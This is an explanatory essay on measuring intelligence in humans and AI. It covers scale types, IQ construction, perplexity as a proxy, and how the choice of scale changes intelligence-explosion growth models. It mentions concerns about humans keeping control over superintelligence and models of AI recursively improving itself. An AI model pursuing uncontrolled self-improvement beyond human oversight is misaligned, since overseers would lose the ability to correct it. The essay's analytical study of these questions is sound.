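# Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Intelligence, and Construct Validity in Comparing Humans with AI

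## What it means to measure intelligence

Intelligence is the ability to reason, learn and solve problems, which people attribute to one another, to other animals and now to computer systems. Psychologists have put numbers on it since the early twentieth century by giving people tests and comparing the results. Developers and research groups do something similar for artificial intelligence (AI), using exams, games and indices that combine many results. Claims based on these numbers differ greatly in what they require. Anyone can check that one AI system answered more exam questions correctly than another. Claiming that it is twice as intelligent requires a scale of intelligence with units and a zero, and claiming that it has reached human level requires a scale that has the same meaning for people and machines.

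On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over a superintelligence (an AI whose intellect exceeds the human one) "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). For the figure to be true, there would have to be some quantity on which a person and the machine differ by a factor of a thousand. Speed is one candidate, since a machine that drafts in four seconds a contract that takes a lawyer a little over an hour is about a thousand times as fast. The number of mistakes each makes is another. But a machine could be a thousand times as fast as the lawyer and make just as many mistakes, and it is not obvious that either ratio measures smartness. Wang may well have meant only "enormously smarter", which needs no unit.

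In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI backs perplexity as the measure. Perplexity scores how well a model predicts text, and the company calls it its "closest approximation of model IQ". Altman and Brockman did not say where the first threshold should be.

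### Construct, score and proxy

The phrase "model IQ" conflates a construct, a test score and a proxy. Intelligence is a construct, an attribute that people cannot observe directly and have to infer from behaviour. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) puts much of what researchers want to know about AI in this class, because no instrument measures capability or risk directly. A test score is the number that a scoring rule assigns to one performance on one set of tasks, such as 41 right answers out of 60. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the construct, used because people think the two vary together. Years of schooling, for example, can serve as a proxy for a person's intelligence. A test score also becomes a proxy when someone interprets it as a fact about the test-taker's intelligence.

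OpenAI uses perplexity, a model's score on the single task of predicting text, as a proxy for intelligence. During pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, defends the measure by arguing that the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a compressor of text, or equivalently a predictor, and that developers' other methods mostly harness that intelligence.

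Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity is useful but covers only pretraining, and that developers' scores are hard to compare because they split text into tokens differently and train on different data. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, though they are almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, and from the shift to models that reason at length before they answer. Some of the similarity in scores may be an artefact, because OpenAI changed how it split text between the two models and tested them on only a small amount of unseen text.

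Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, improve when perplexity is held constant. Ivanov measured improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). Among reasoning models of equal perplexity, the index rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov was unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models. If it does, about half of the measured progress would occur with no change in the proxy, perplexity.

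A defender of perplexity as a measure of intelligence could reply that if post-training only harnesses intelligence acquired in pretraining, then GPT-5.2 was about as intelligent as GPT-4, though far more useful. A critic would answer that a system that solves problems its predecessor could not is more intelligent, whichever stage of training produced the gain. More perplexity measurements will not settle this disagreement, because the two sides use "intelligence" to mean different constructs.

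Published definitions of intelligence differ too. In 1994, 52 researchers signed a statement by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson that described intelligence as a very general mental capability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly and learn quickly from experience. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed this definition as a formula. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. Suppose one system has mastered ten games after a million practice rounds of each, and another has mastered six after a hundred rounds of each. The first ranks higher on the range of goals it can achieve after training, but the second ranks higher under Chollet's definition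 because it needed far less practice.

### Qualitative and quantitative measures

A qualitative measure describes, sorts or orders things without giving amounts. Examples include a teacher's written report, the categories "narrow" and "general" AI, Jean Piaget's stages of child development, and a ranking of chess players. A quantitative measure assigns numbers whose differences, and sometimes ratios, correspond to differences and ratios in the attribute being measured. Perrier recounts that Aristotle held that quantities can be equal or unequal, while qualities come in degrees. A ranking is still qualitative when its places are numbered, because the numbers don't show how far apart the places are. A runner in second place, for example, may have finished a stride or a minute behind the winner.

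The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known qualitative scheme for minds beyond the human level, dividing them into three types. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a digital copy of a human brain that runs ten thousand times as fast and could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of lesser minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing thinker or institution across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Its advantage is like that of humans over other animals, which could not match human thought even if they had more time.

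Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality), only speed has a natural ratio, so "a thousand times faster" has a clear meaning. The members of a collective can be counted, but a thousand scientists do not reliably make a thousand times as many discoveries as one scientist, and their discoveries are not a thousand times as good. Bostrom offered no unit for quality. He also did not rank the three forms, arguing that any of them could eventually build the others and that there may be no definite order among their immediate powers. The scheme helps clarify which kind of advantage people mean when they talk about smarter machines, but it was not meant to measure that advantage.

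### Four kinds of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physical scientists and psychologists to decide whether it was possible to measure human sensation. After seven years the members still disagreed, mostly over the word "measure". One member held that a law relating the strength of a sensation to its stimulus was meaningless until someone defined what it meant to add sensations. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) by defining measurement more broadly, as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. He then sorted scales by what the rules allow.

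| Scale | What the measurer must be able to establish | Changes that leave the scale intact | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two things are the same | Any one-to-one swap of labels | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Also which of two things has more | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Also whether two differences are equal | x′ = ax + b, with a positive | Temperature in Celsius |
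| Ratio | Also whether two ratios are equal | x′ = ax, with a positive | Length, temperature in kelvin |

The permitted changes in the third column are those that preserve everything the measurer had established. If we know only which of five minerals scratches which, then 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 record that knowledge equally well. Mathematicians call a change that preserves order a monotone transformation. Stevens used the permitted changes to decide which statistics suit which scale, and later theorists extended the test to statements. They held that a claim about values on a scale is meaningful only if it stays true, or stays false, under every change the scale permits.

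Temperature illustrates the rule. In Celsius, a day at 20 degrees has twice the reading of a day at 10, but in Fahrenheit the readings are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. The ratio changes because Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, with zero points set by convention. Comparisons of differences hold on both scales. The rise from 20 to 40 °C is double the rise from 10 to 20 °C, and in Fahrenheit it is still double, 36 degrees against 18. Ratios of temperatures are meaningful on the kelvin scale because it starts at absolute zero. On that scale the two days are at about 293 and 283, a ratio of 1.035.

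Averages can mislead on an ordinal scale, where only the order of the marks carries information. Suppose a judge marks two AI systems on three tasks, giving system A 4, 4 and 4 and system B 1, 3 and 7. A has the higher average, 4 against 3.67. Squaring every mark keeps the order but gives B the higher average, 19.67 against 16, so the claim that A has the higher average fails the test for ordinal marks. The claim that A has the higher median passes, because it is true both before and after squaring.

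The same problem arises with perplexity. Pachocki treats it as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, and for ranking models it is, since the loss is the logarithm of the perplexity. Three models with perplexities of 16, 8 and 4 have losses of 4, 3 and 2 bits. The two improvements are the same size in loss, but in perplexity the first is twice as large as the second. Both descriptions are correct about text prediction, but neither gives any reason to call the two gains in intelligence equal, or to call one double the other.

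The same number can also be on different scales for different purposes. A benchmark score of 60% is exactly double a score of 30% as a share of tasks solved, but as a measure of capability, meaning what a system can do in a stated range of tasks and conditions, the scores can probably be used only to rank systems. Perrier describes measurement as a mapping from a relation such as "is at least as capable as" onto the relation "greater than or equal to" among numbers. For the mapping to work, even as a ranking, the relation must be consistent, so that if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C. If one system is better at mathematics and another at prose, somebody has to decide how much each skill counts before the systems can be ranked.

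Many statisticians dislike treating Stevens's scheme as a rulebook. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complained that it had dominated social statistics for almost fifty years and that its users had never dealt with the early criticisms. Stevens himself was less strict than some of his followers. He admitted that psychologists often got fruitful results from averaging ordinal data, and warned only that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. That seems fair for prediction, since a researcher who averages test scores to forecast exam grades can check the forecasts against the grades. A claim that one person is "twice as intelligent" as another can't be checked that way. Whether attributes like intelligence are quantities at all is a separate dispute, which drove much of the half-century of work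 that the handbook chapter *Representational Measurement Theory* surveys.

### How an IQ score is built

The intelligence quotient, or IQ, was originally a quotient of two ages. In 1912 the psychologist William Stern proposed dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age, and Lewis Terman later multiplied the result by 100. A ten-year-old who did as well as a typical fifteen-year-old scored 150, meaning that the child's mental age was 50% higher than their actual age. The method did not work for adults, whose test results do not keep rising with age. Starting in 1939, David Wechsler's tests replaced it with a different way of calculating IQ, which test-makers still use.

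They first give the test to a large sample of people in each age group. A new test-taker's raw score then gets a rank among people of the same age. The test-maker finds the point on a normal curve (the symmetrical bell curve of statistics) that has the same share of people below it, and expresses that point as z, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. The last step is a formula:

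IQ = 100 + 15z

An IQ is a position within a group, so identical performances can get different IQs when the groups differ. Suppose a thirty-year-old answers 41 of 60 questions correctly and scores higher than 84% of people that age. That rank corresponds to z = 1 and an IQ of 115. A seventy-year-old with the same 41 answers might score higher than 93% of people that age, and would get an IQ of 122.

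On a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, an IQ of 150 corresponds to z = 3.33, which about one person in 2,300 exceeds. It does not mean "50% more" intelligence than an IQ of 100, because that percentage depends on the mean and standard deviation, which are chosen by convention. With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, which Wechsler's tests use for their separate parts, the same person with the same answers and rank would score 20, or 100% more than the average. With a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, they would score 833, or 67% more.

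Equal differences in IQ stay equal when the scale's mean and standard deviation are changed, which makes IQ look like an interval scale, but they do not stay equal when the scores are fitted to a distribution with a different shape.

| IQ | Share of the age group below | People per one higher scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 2 |
| 115 | 84.1% | about 6 |
| 130 | 97.7% | 44 |
| 145 | 99.87% | about 740 |

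IQ points, percentiles and rarity all put people in the same order, but they give different distances between them. In IQ points, the step from 100 to 115 equals the step from 130 to 145. By share of the population overtaken, the lower step is about sixteen times as large, and by rarity the upper step is far larger. The steps are equal in IQ points because test-makers chose to fit the ranks to a normal curve. They would be more than a convention if there were independent evidence that intelligence follows that curve, but ranks alone cannot provide it. Stevens seems to have had doubts too. In his 1959 version of the classification, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, raw scores are ordinal, and standard scores, which include IQ, are listed under interval scales with a question mark.

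Stevens was less concerned about the lack of a true zero. He wrote in 1946 that psychologists seldom need one, because people usually have a large amount of the attributes being measured compared with the differences between them, just as everyday temperatures are all far above absolute zero. That is a reasonable justification for comparing people with each other, but it does not support the claim that a machine is a thousand times smarter than any person, because a factor of a thousand has no meaning until someone defines zero intelligence.

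## Why models of AI growth need more than a ranking

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design a still better one, and so on. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Researchers have since tried to model how fast the successive machines would improve. To do so, they have to represent intelligence, or some substitute for it, in an equation, which requires more information than the order in which systems rank.

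### The growth equation

The standard model has a single quantity, A, for the capability of the best AI system at time t. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the rate at which capability, A, rises. The constant k scales that rate, and the exponent r determines how much it depends on current capability. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement. If r is 2, doubling A quadruples it. If r is 0, capability makes no difference to the rate, and if r is negative, progress slows as systems improve.

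The table below starts A at 1 and sets k so that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Shape of growth | Years taken by the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 1, 2, 4 |
| ½ | Quadratic | 1, 1.41, 2 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 1, 0.5, 0.25 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. When r is below 1, the doublings get slower, though A still rises without limit. When r is above 1, they get faster, and their times add up to a finite total. If r = 2 and the first doubling takes one year, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years, and A passes every finite value before then. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Modellers generally take the equation to describe only part of the growth and expect it to stop holding before the singularity.

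### What a change of scale does to r

Suppose one research group measures capability by A and another by B = A^p, where p is any positive number. The two groups rank all systems identically. By the chain rule, dB/dt is pA^(p−1) times kA^r, and writing A as B^(1/p) gives

dB/dt = pk × B^(1 + (r − 1)/p)

The second group therefore finds an exponent of 1 + (r − 1)/p where the first found r. If A is 1, 4, 9 and 16 in four successive years, it grows quadratically and r = ½. A group that uses the square root of A (p = ½) records 1, 2, 3 and 4 and finds an exponent of 0. The first group reports that progress is speeding up, and the second reports that it is steady. If A grows with r = 2, a group using A² finds an exponent of 1.5 and a group using the square root finds 3.

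Changes of this kind never move the exponent from one side of 1 to the other, because (r − 1)/p has the same sign as r − 1. Groups whose scales differ only by a power will therefore agree on whether the doublings are getting faster. But other changes of scale also preserve order. If B is the logarithm of A, then dB/dt = kA^(r−1), which equals k when r = 1, so exponential growth in A becomes linear growth in B. The table shows one imaginary AI system on three scales that all rank its yearly versions in the same order.

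| Year | log₂ A | A | 2^A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 256 |
| Shape | Linear | Exponential | Doubly exponential |

Even adding a constant changes the growth rates. If a test-maker adds 100 to every value of A, the readings become 101, 102, 104 and 108, and the yearly growth rates are about 1%, 2% and 4%. Someone who looked only at those percentages would conclude that growth was faster than exponential. An interval scale allows such shifts of the zero point, so a percentage growth rate for intelligence, like a ratio of two intelligences, requires a true zero.

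A modeller who has only a ranking can make progress follow any rising curve. For example, they could label each system with the date when the best AI first reached that system's level. These labels put the systems in the right order as long as the best AI keeps improving. On this scale, AI progress is exactly linear by construction, at one year per year.

### What survives a change of scale

Ord's paper, published in August 2026, separates two problems with putting intelligence into a growth equation. The familiar problem is that researchers disagree about what intelligence is. The less familiar one is that even if they agreed and could rank every AI system, they would still have to decide which numbers to give the systems. Ord gives the example of chess, where AI progress looks linear in Elo ratings but exponential in playing strength, because Elo ratings are logarithms of playing strength.

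To find out which conclusions depend on that decision, Ord replaces kA^r with any function f(A) that stays positive. The time needed to climb a small step dA is dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity is the sum of all those steps:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from the starting level to infinity

If the sum is finite, there is a singularity at t*. The sum is finite for f(A) = A². It is infinite for f(A) = A, where exponential growth continues forever. It is also infinite for f(A) = A log A, although A then grows faster than any exponential. This is doubly exponential growth, the kind in the last column of the table above. In the standard equation, faster-than-exponential growth always ends in a singularity, but Ord's more general version shows that it doesn't have to.

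Singularities and faster-than-exponential growth also behave differently when the scale changes. If A passes every finite number before 1 January 2040, so does its logarithm, because logarithms have no upper bound. Ord calls two measures similar if neither can grow without bound unless the other does, and shows that similar measures always agree on whether there is a singularity. They can disagree on whether growth is faster than exponential. If A grows doubly exponentially, its logarithm grows exponentially, and the logarithm of that logarithm grows linearly.

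A modeller can use this result without equal units, but has to know the order of the systems and that if one measure grows without bound, so do the others. Unfortunately, the result applies to the less likely of the two forecasts. Ord points out that AI systems improve in steps, and defines the generation time as the time taken by one round of AI building better AI. Suppose capability starts at 2 and each generation squares it. With a fixed generation time of six months, capability reaches 65,536 after two years and remains finite after any number of years. A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period, as they do if each is half as long as the last. Capability then only has to grow without bound, so the size of each gain hardly matters.

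Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, since a new method of pretraining takes months and a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades. The default explosive case is then faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, and whether growth is faster than exponential depends on the choice of scale. But developers can measure generation time itself on a ratio scale, using a clock, and Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report it.

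The invariance result also concerns behaviour at infinity, whereas all data come from a finite range. If growth in some measure rises from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%, that pattern might continue forever without a singularity, or a different pattern might replace it and produce one. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range cannot determine which will happen without strong assumptions about the shape of f.

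### A singularity in the measure

A measure can also reach infinity while nothing remarkable happens to the system. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe how long a machine runs before it fails. Suppose an AI system gets 4 in every 100 tasks wrong, and its developers cut that number by one each month. Over four months, its accuracy rises steadily from 96% to 100%, while the average number of tasks per mistake rises from 25 to 33, 50, 100 and then infinity.

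The tasks-per-mistake figures fit the growth equation exactly, with r = 2, because they are the reciprocal of an error rate that falls linearly. The accuracy figures fit it with r = 0. A forecaster who had only the first series could correctly predict a singularity in the fourth month, but this would mean only that the system stopped making mistakes on tasks of that type.

Physicists call an infinity that comes only from the choice of coordinates a coordinate singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for what we now call a black hole contained an infinity at its outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates. The infinity at the centre remained when they changed coordinates. Accuracy and mean time between failures are not similar measures in Ord's sense, because only accuracy has a maximum, so the invariance result does not apply to them.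 Ord gives the same warning about time horizon, the evaluation group METR's measure of the length of tasks an AI system can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on one kind of task, but it might still learn more slowly than a person or have fewer original ideas.

### Modelling something other than intelligence

Most modellers have avoided these problems by using a different quantity in the equation. Computing speed was the earliest choice. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* describes a model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Solomonoff counted computer scientists, human and artificial together, and assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles at a rate proportional to their number. Each improvement in computing adds artificial computer scientists, who speed up the next improvement. If computing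 power per dollar doubles every four years when machines first match people, the number of computer scientists in the model becomes infinite in less than five years. With a hundredth of the spending on AI, this takes a little over 21 years.

In the roboticist Hans Moravec's simplest model, the speed of computers is V = e^X, where X is the world's knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate equal to V. Speed then follows the growth equation with r = 2. Knowledge is the logarithm of speed, so both become infinite at the same moment, as Ord's result requires. Before then they grow very differently. When computers have become a million times faster, X has risen by only about 14. Moravec later decided that e^X was far too optimistic and showed that weaker links between knowledge and speed could also produce a singularity.

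Speed has a true zero and meaningful ratios, but it doesn't measure the quality of thinking. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objection that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers minds that run a million times as fast as human ones. In under 21 hours, they would experience as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing, and Yudkowsky finds it absurd to expect that they would still need eighteen months to produce the next generation of chips. Both points seem right, because speed multiplies whatever a mind can already do. A speed model can describe fast researchers, but it has to start with machines that can already do research.

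Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion. If a whole simulated society sped up uniformly, its members would observe no change, while people outside would soon be unable to follow events inside. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one.

Recent economic models use computational efficiency, the amount of useful work an AI system does with a given amount of computing. As Ord recounts, they start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

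dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. With a fixed L, growth is slower than exponential. But if AI systems do the research, L equals computing power, C, multiplied by the systems' efficiency, A. Replacing L with CA and holding C constant gives the standard growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, r is 1.3 and there is a singularity. If β is 1 instead, r is 0.8, and efficiency still accelerates, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

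Efficiency can reasonably go into such an equation, because "half the computing for the same result" has a clear meaning. Ord objects that the equation then describes an efficiency explosion, or more exactly a labour explosion, in which ever more workers of unchanged ability join the project. He treats this as a lower bound on what could happen, because AI systems could also use their research time to make themselves more intelligent. He says nobody has yet modelled that possibility.

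Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the labour approach with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same computers can then run two researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before.

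To include better thinking in their model, Eth and Davidson count an improvement in capability as a doubling if it raises the AI systems' total cognitive output as much as doubling their efficiency would. This converts better researchers into an equivalent number of extra researchers. The conversion works when extra copies could have done the same job, but it fails if one system finds a proof that no number of copies of its predecessor would have found. Eth and Davidson regard new capabilities, which are harder to convert this way, as much more important than pure gains in efficiency.

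How much output each additional copy would add is uncertain too. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, one participant was confident that doubling the number of digital researchers would roughly double their output. Another agreed for the first few copies of a talented engineer but expected diminishing returns after that.

Yudkowsky wanted to study returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking power an AI system gains by using the thinking power it has to improve itself. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron and grows if it leads to more than one. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a multiplication factor of only 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky suggests that AI self-improvement would fizzle out with a factor below 1, gradually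 speed up economic growth with a factor slightly above 1, and let a single AI system improve itself very rapidly with a factor far above 1.

Yudkowsky declined to define intelligence for this purpose. He argued that someone can point to a fire and ask why it is hot without first knowing what fire is, and that if a machine can build molecular factories, it hardly matters whether anyone calls it intelligent. This is a fair way to pose the question, but it leaves the multiplication factor without a value. Physicists can count the neutrons that go in and come out, but nobody has a unit for comparing the thinking put in with the thinking gained. Yudkowsky accepted that the work remained to be done and proposed looking at separate, observable returns, such as how chess programs improve with computing power and with programmers' time.

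### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers tried in 2010 to argue for an intelligence explosion without any such unit. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, restated the argument as three premises:

1. There will be AI at the human level, within centuries.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be greater-than-human AI (AI+) within decades.
3. If there is AI+, then within further decades there will be AI as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse (AI++).

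It follows that there will be AI++. Every premise is conditional on there being no obstacle, such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build the systems.

The main support for the first premise is that engineers could eventually emulate a human brain on a computer. This argument doesn't require a scale of intelligence, because an emulation that does everything the brain does will match it on any measure. Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that engineers will probably be able to extend the technologies that produce human-level AI at least a little further. This requires only a ranking, since AI+ just has to rank above people. For example, an emulation that ran faster than the brain it copied would be at least as good at every task and better at many.

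The third premise compares the gap between AI++ and people with the gap between people and mice, so it needs at least an interval scale. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which comes in two versions. In the 2012 reply, increasing a designer's intelligence by δ increases the intelligence of the systems it can design by δ. In the 2010 paper, quoted in Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the increases are "proportionate", and Chalmers gives 10% as an example. Starting from 100, steps of 10 give 110, 120 and 130, while steps of 10% give 110, 121 and 133. Taking logarithms turns equal percentage steps into equal additive ones, so the two versions could be one thesis on two scales. Chalmers would still have to say which scale of intelligence the thesis is true on.

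The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers's argument that each system could be better than the last and yet the series might never pass a certain limit, because the improvements might keep shrinking. Chalmers replied that the argument stipulates that every improvement is at least a fixed size, δ. But the same improvements can shrink on one scale and grow on another. Suppose successive systems make errors on 10%, 1% and 0.1% of tasks. Measured by accuracy, the gains are 9 and 0.9 percentage points, and the series approaches a limit of 100%. Measured by tasks per error, the systems score 10, 100 and 1,000, and each gain is ten times the last.

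The proportionality thesis would not need equal units if Chalmers claimed instead that AI systems at every level short of AI++ can build better ones, and that their successors do not keep improving forever without passing some such level. That claim concerns only order and the absence of a ceiling. But it is close to what the argument has to prove, and the proportionality thesis was supposed to be the reason to believe it. Chalmers says that the success of the whole argument may depend largely on this thesis and on what he calls the structure of intelligence space, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the thesis.

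Chalmers also tried to avoid a general measure of intelligence by arguing from specific capacities. In Hutter's summary, many cognitive capacities are correlated with intelligence and might explode, so intelligence might explode too. This approach is attractive because some specific capacities have natural units. For instance, a programming system might halve the computing needed to train its successor. Hutter mostly agrees with the reasoning, but complains that it leaves unclear what a society of extremely intelligent beings would be like.

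A correlation between two capacities also does not guarantee that if one grows without limit, the other will too. Suppose one capacity, A, doubles each year from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, while another equals 1 − 1/A and goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The two always rise together, so their rank correlation is perfect, but the second never reaches 1 even though the first has no limit. To infer an explosion in intelligence from an explosion in programming skill, Chalmers would need intelligence to grow without limit whenever programming skill does. A correlation among people cannot show that, because people occupy a narrow range.

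The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a different worry, that any measure devised by humans would be too human-centred to capture intelligence properly. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would matter. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but improvements can still be shrinking on one human-centred measure and not on another.

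Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by observing that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, and that it is little evidence of what happens after many rounds of self-improvement. The example also switches from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Restating the thesis purely in terms of design ability does not help, because Turing's machines could not design anything, and the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was surely large.

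Chalmers reports a parody of the AI argument that shows the same difficulty. Someone in an audience at Berkeley suggested that if we could teach a "superteacher", a teacher better than any existing one, the superteacher could teach still better teachers, and there would be a teaching explosion. Few people believe this would happen. A teacher who is 10% better than another does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Chalmers thinks a defender of the AI argument can reply that designing AI is different because human brains limit what teaching can achieve.

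### Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions

Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he objects to claims about growth. Defenders of an intelligence explosion usually have in mind machines that are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and even exponential growth can take a long time to produce them. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, or twenty years with a doubling every two years. Most defenders have therefore assumed hyperbolic growth, and Thorstad thinks they have given too little reason to expect it to last.

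One objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing behind it. Thorstad cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. For chess and Go, however, the study used Elo ratings, which are logarithms of playing strength. A linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in playing strength, so these results do not show that intelligence grew slowly. The other three tasks need separate treatment, but a score with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct predictions, cannot grow exponentially for long.

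The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022. Thorstad answers that anyone who says computers became 33 million times more intelligent must explain in what sense, and why intelligence in that sense should bring a proportional increase in the ability to design AI. The reply about Elo shows only that progress in chess is exponential on some scale. It gives no reason to think that this scale is the one that matters for AI research.

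Another objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Keeping up the pace of progress in chips took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Eth and Davidson accept that returns diminish and ask whether they diminish fast enough to stop an explosion. They look at how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If the number is above 1, returns are not diminishing fast enough to stop an explosion. (This number is different from the r of the growth equation, though the threshold for both is 1.) For image recognition, they cite the research group Epoch's estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess, the estimate is 0.8.

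These estimates weaken the objection but do not remove it, because the range for image recognition includes values on both sides of the threshold. Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors per chip, can even support the defenders. Transistor counts doubled about 25 times over fifty years, while yearly research effort doubled only about four times over a slightly shorter period, so the returns were very high when measured in transistors per unit of effort. Thorstad counts this history as evidence of diminishing returns because each doubling took more researchers than the last, and because he doubts that more transistors bring proportionally more intelligence.

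Bottlenecks and physical limits are harder to dismiss. If a tenth of the time a process takes cannot be shortened, the process can become at most ten times as fast. Chip factories take time to build, and transistors cannot shrink far below their present size. Eth and Davidson reply that a software explosion would not need new chips, and that better algorithms have repeatedly cut the computing needed for experiments and training runs. Ord's floor on generation times supports Thorstad, at least against a singularity, but it would still allow fast exponential growth until capability approached some ceiling. Chalmers would be surprised if evolution had happened to produce a species close to that ceiling.

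Thorstad's most general objection is that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. How extraordinary the claim is depends partly on the scale used to measure intelligence. AI that is a thousand times as intelligent as people sounds much more ambitious than AI that scores 3 points higher than people, but the two describe the same gap if the second scale is the base-10 logarithm of the first. Nobody has shown that either scale measures intelligence.

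Defenders can avoid the problem by making a claim about when AI reaches certain levels. Ord notes that if automation made AI research ten times as fast, each year would bring the progress that human researchers alone would have made in a decade. This claim remains true under any change of scale that keeps the levels in order, and it requires no unit of intelligence and no singularity. Thorstad's points about scarce ideas and bottlenecks apply to it directly. Testing it, though, would require estimating when people working without AI would have reached the same levels.

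## Whether intelligence is a quantity at all

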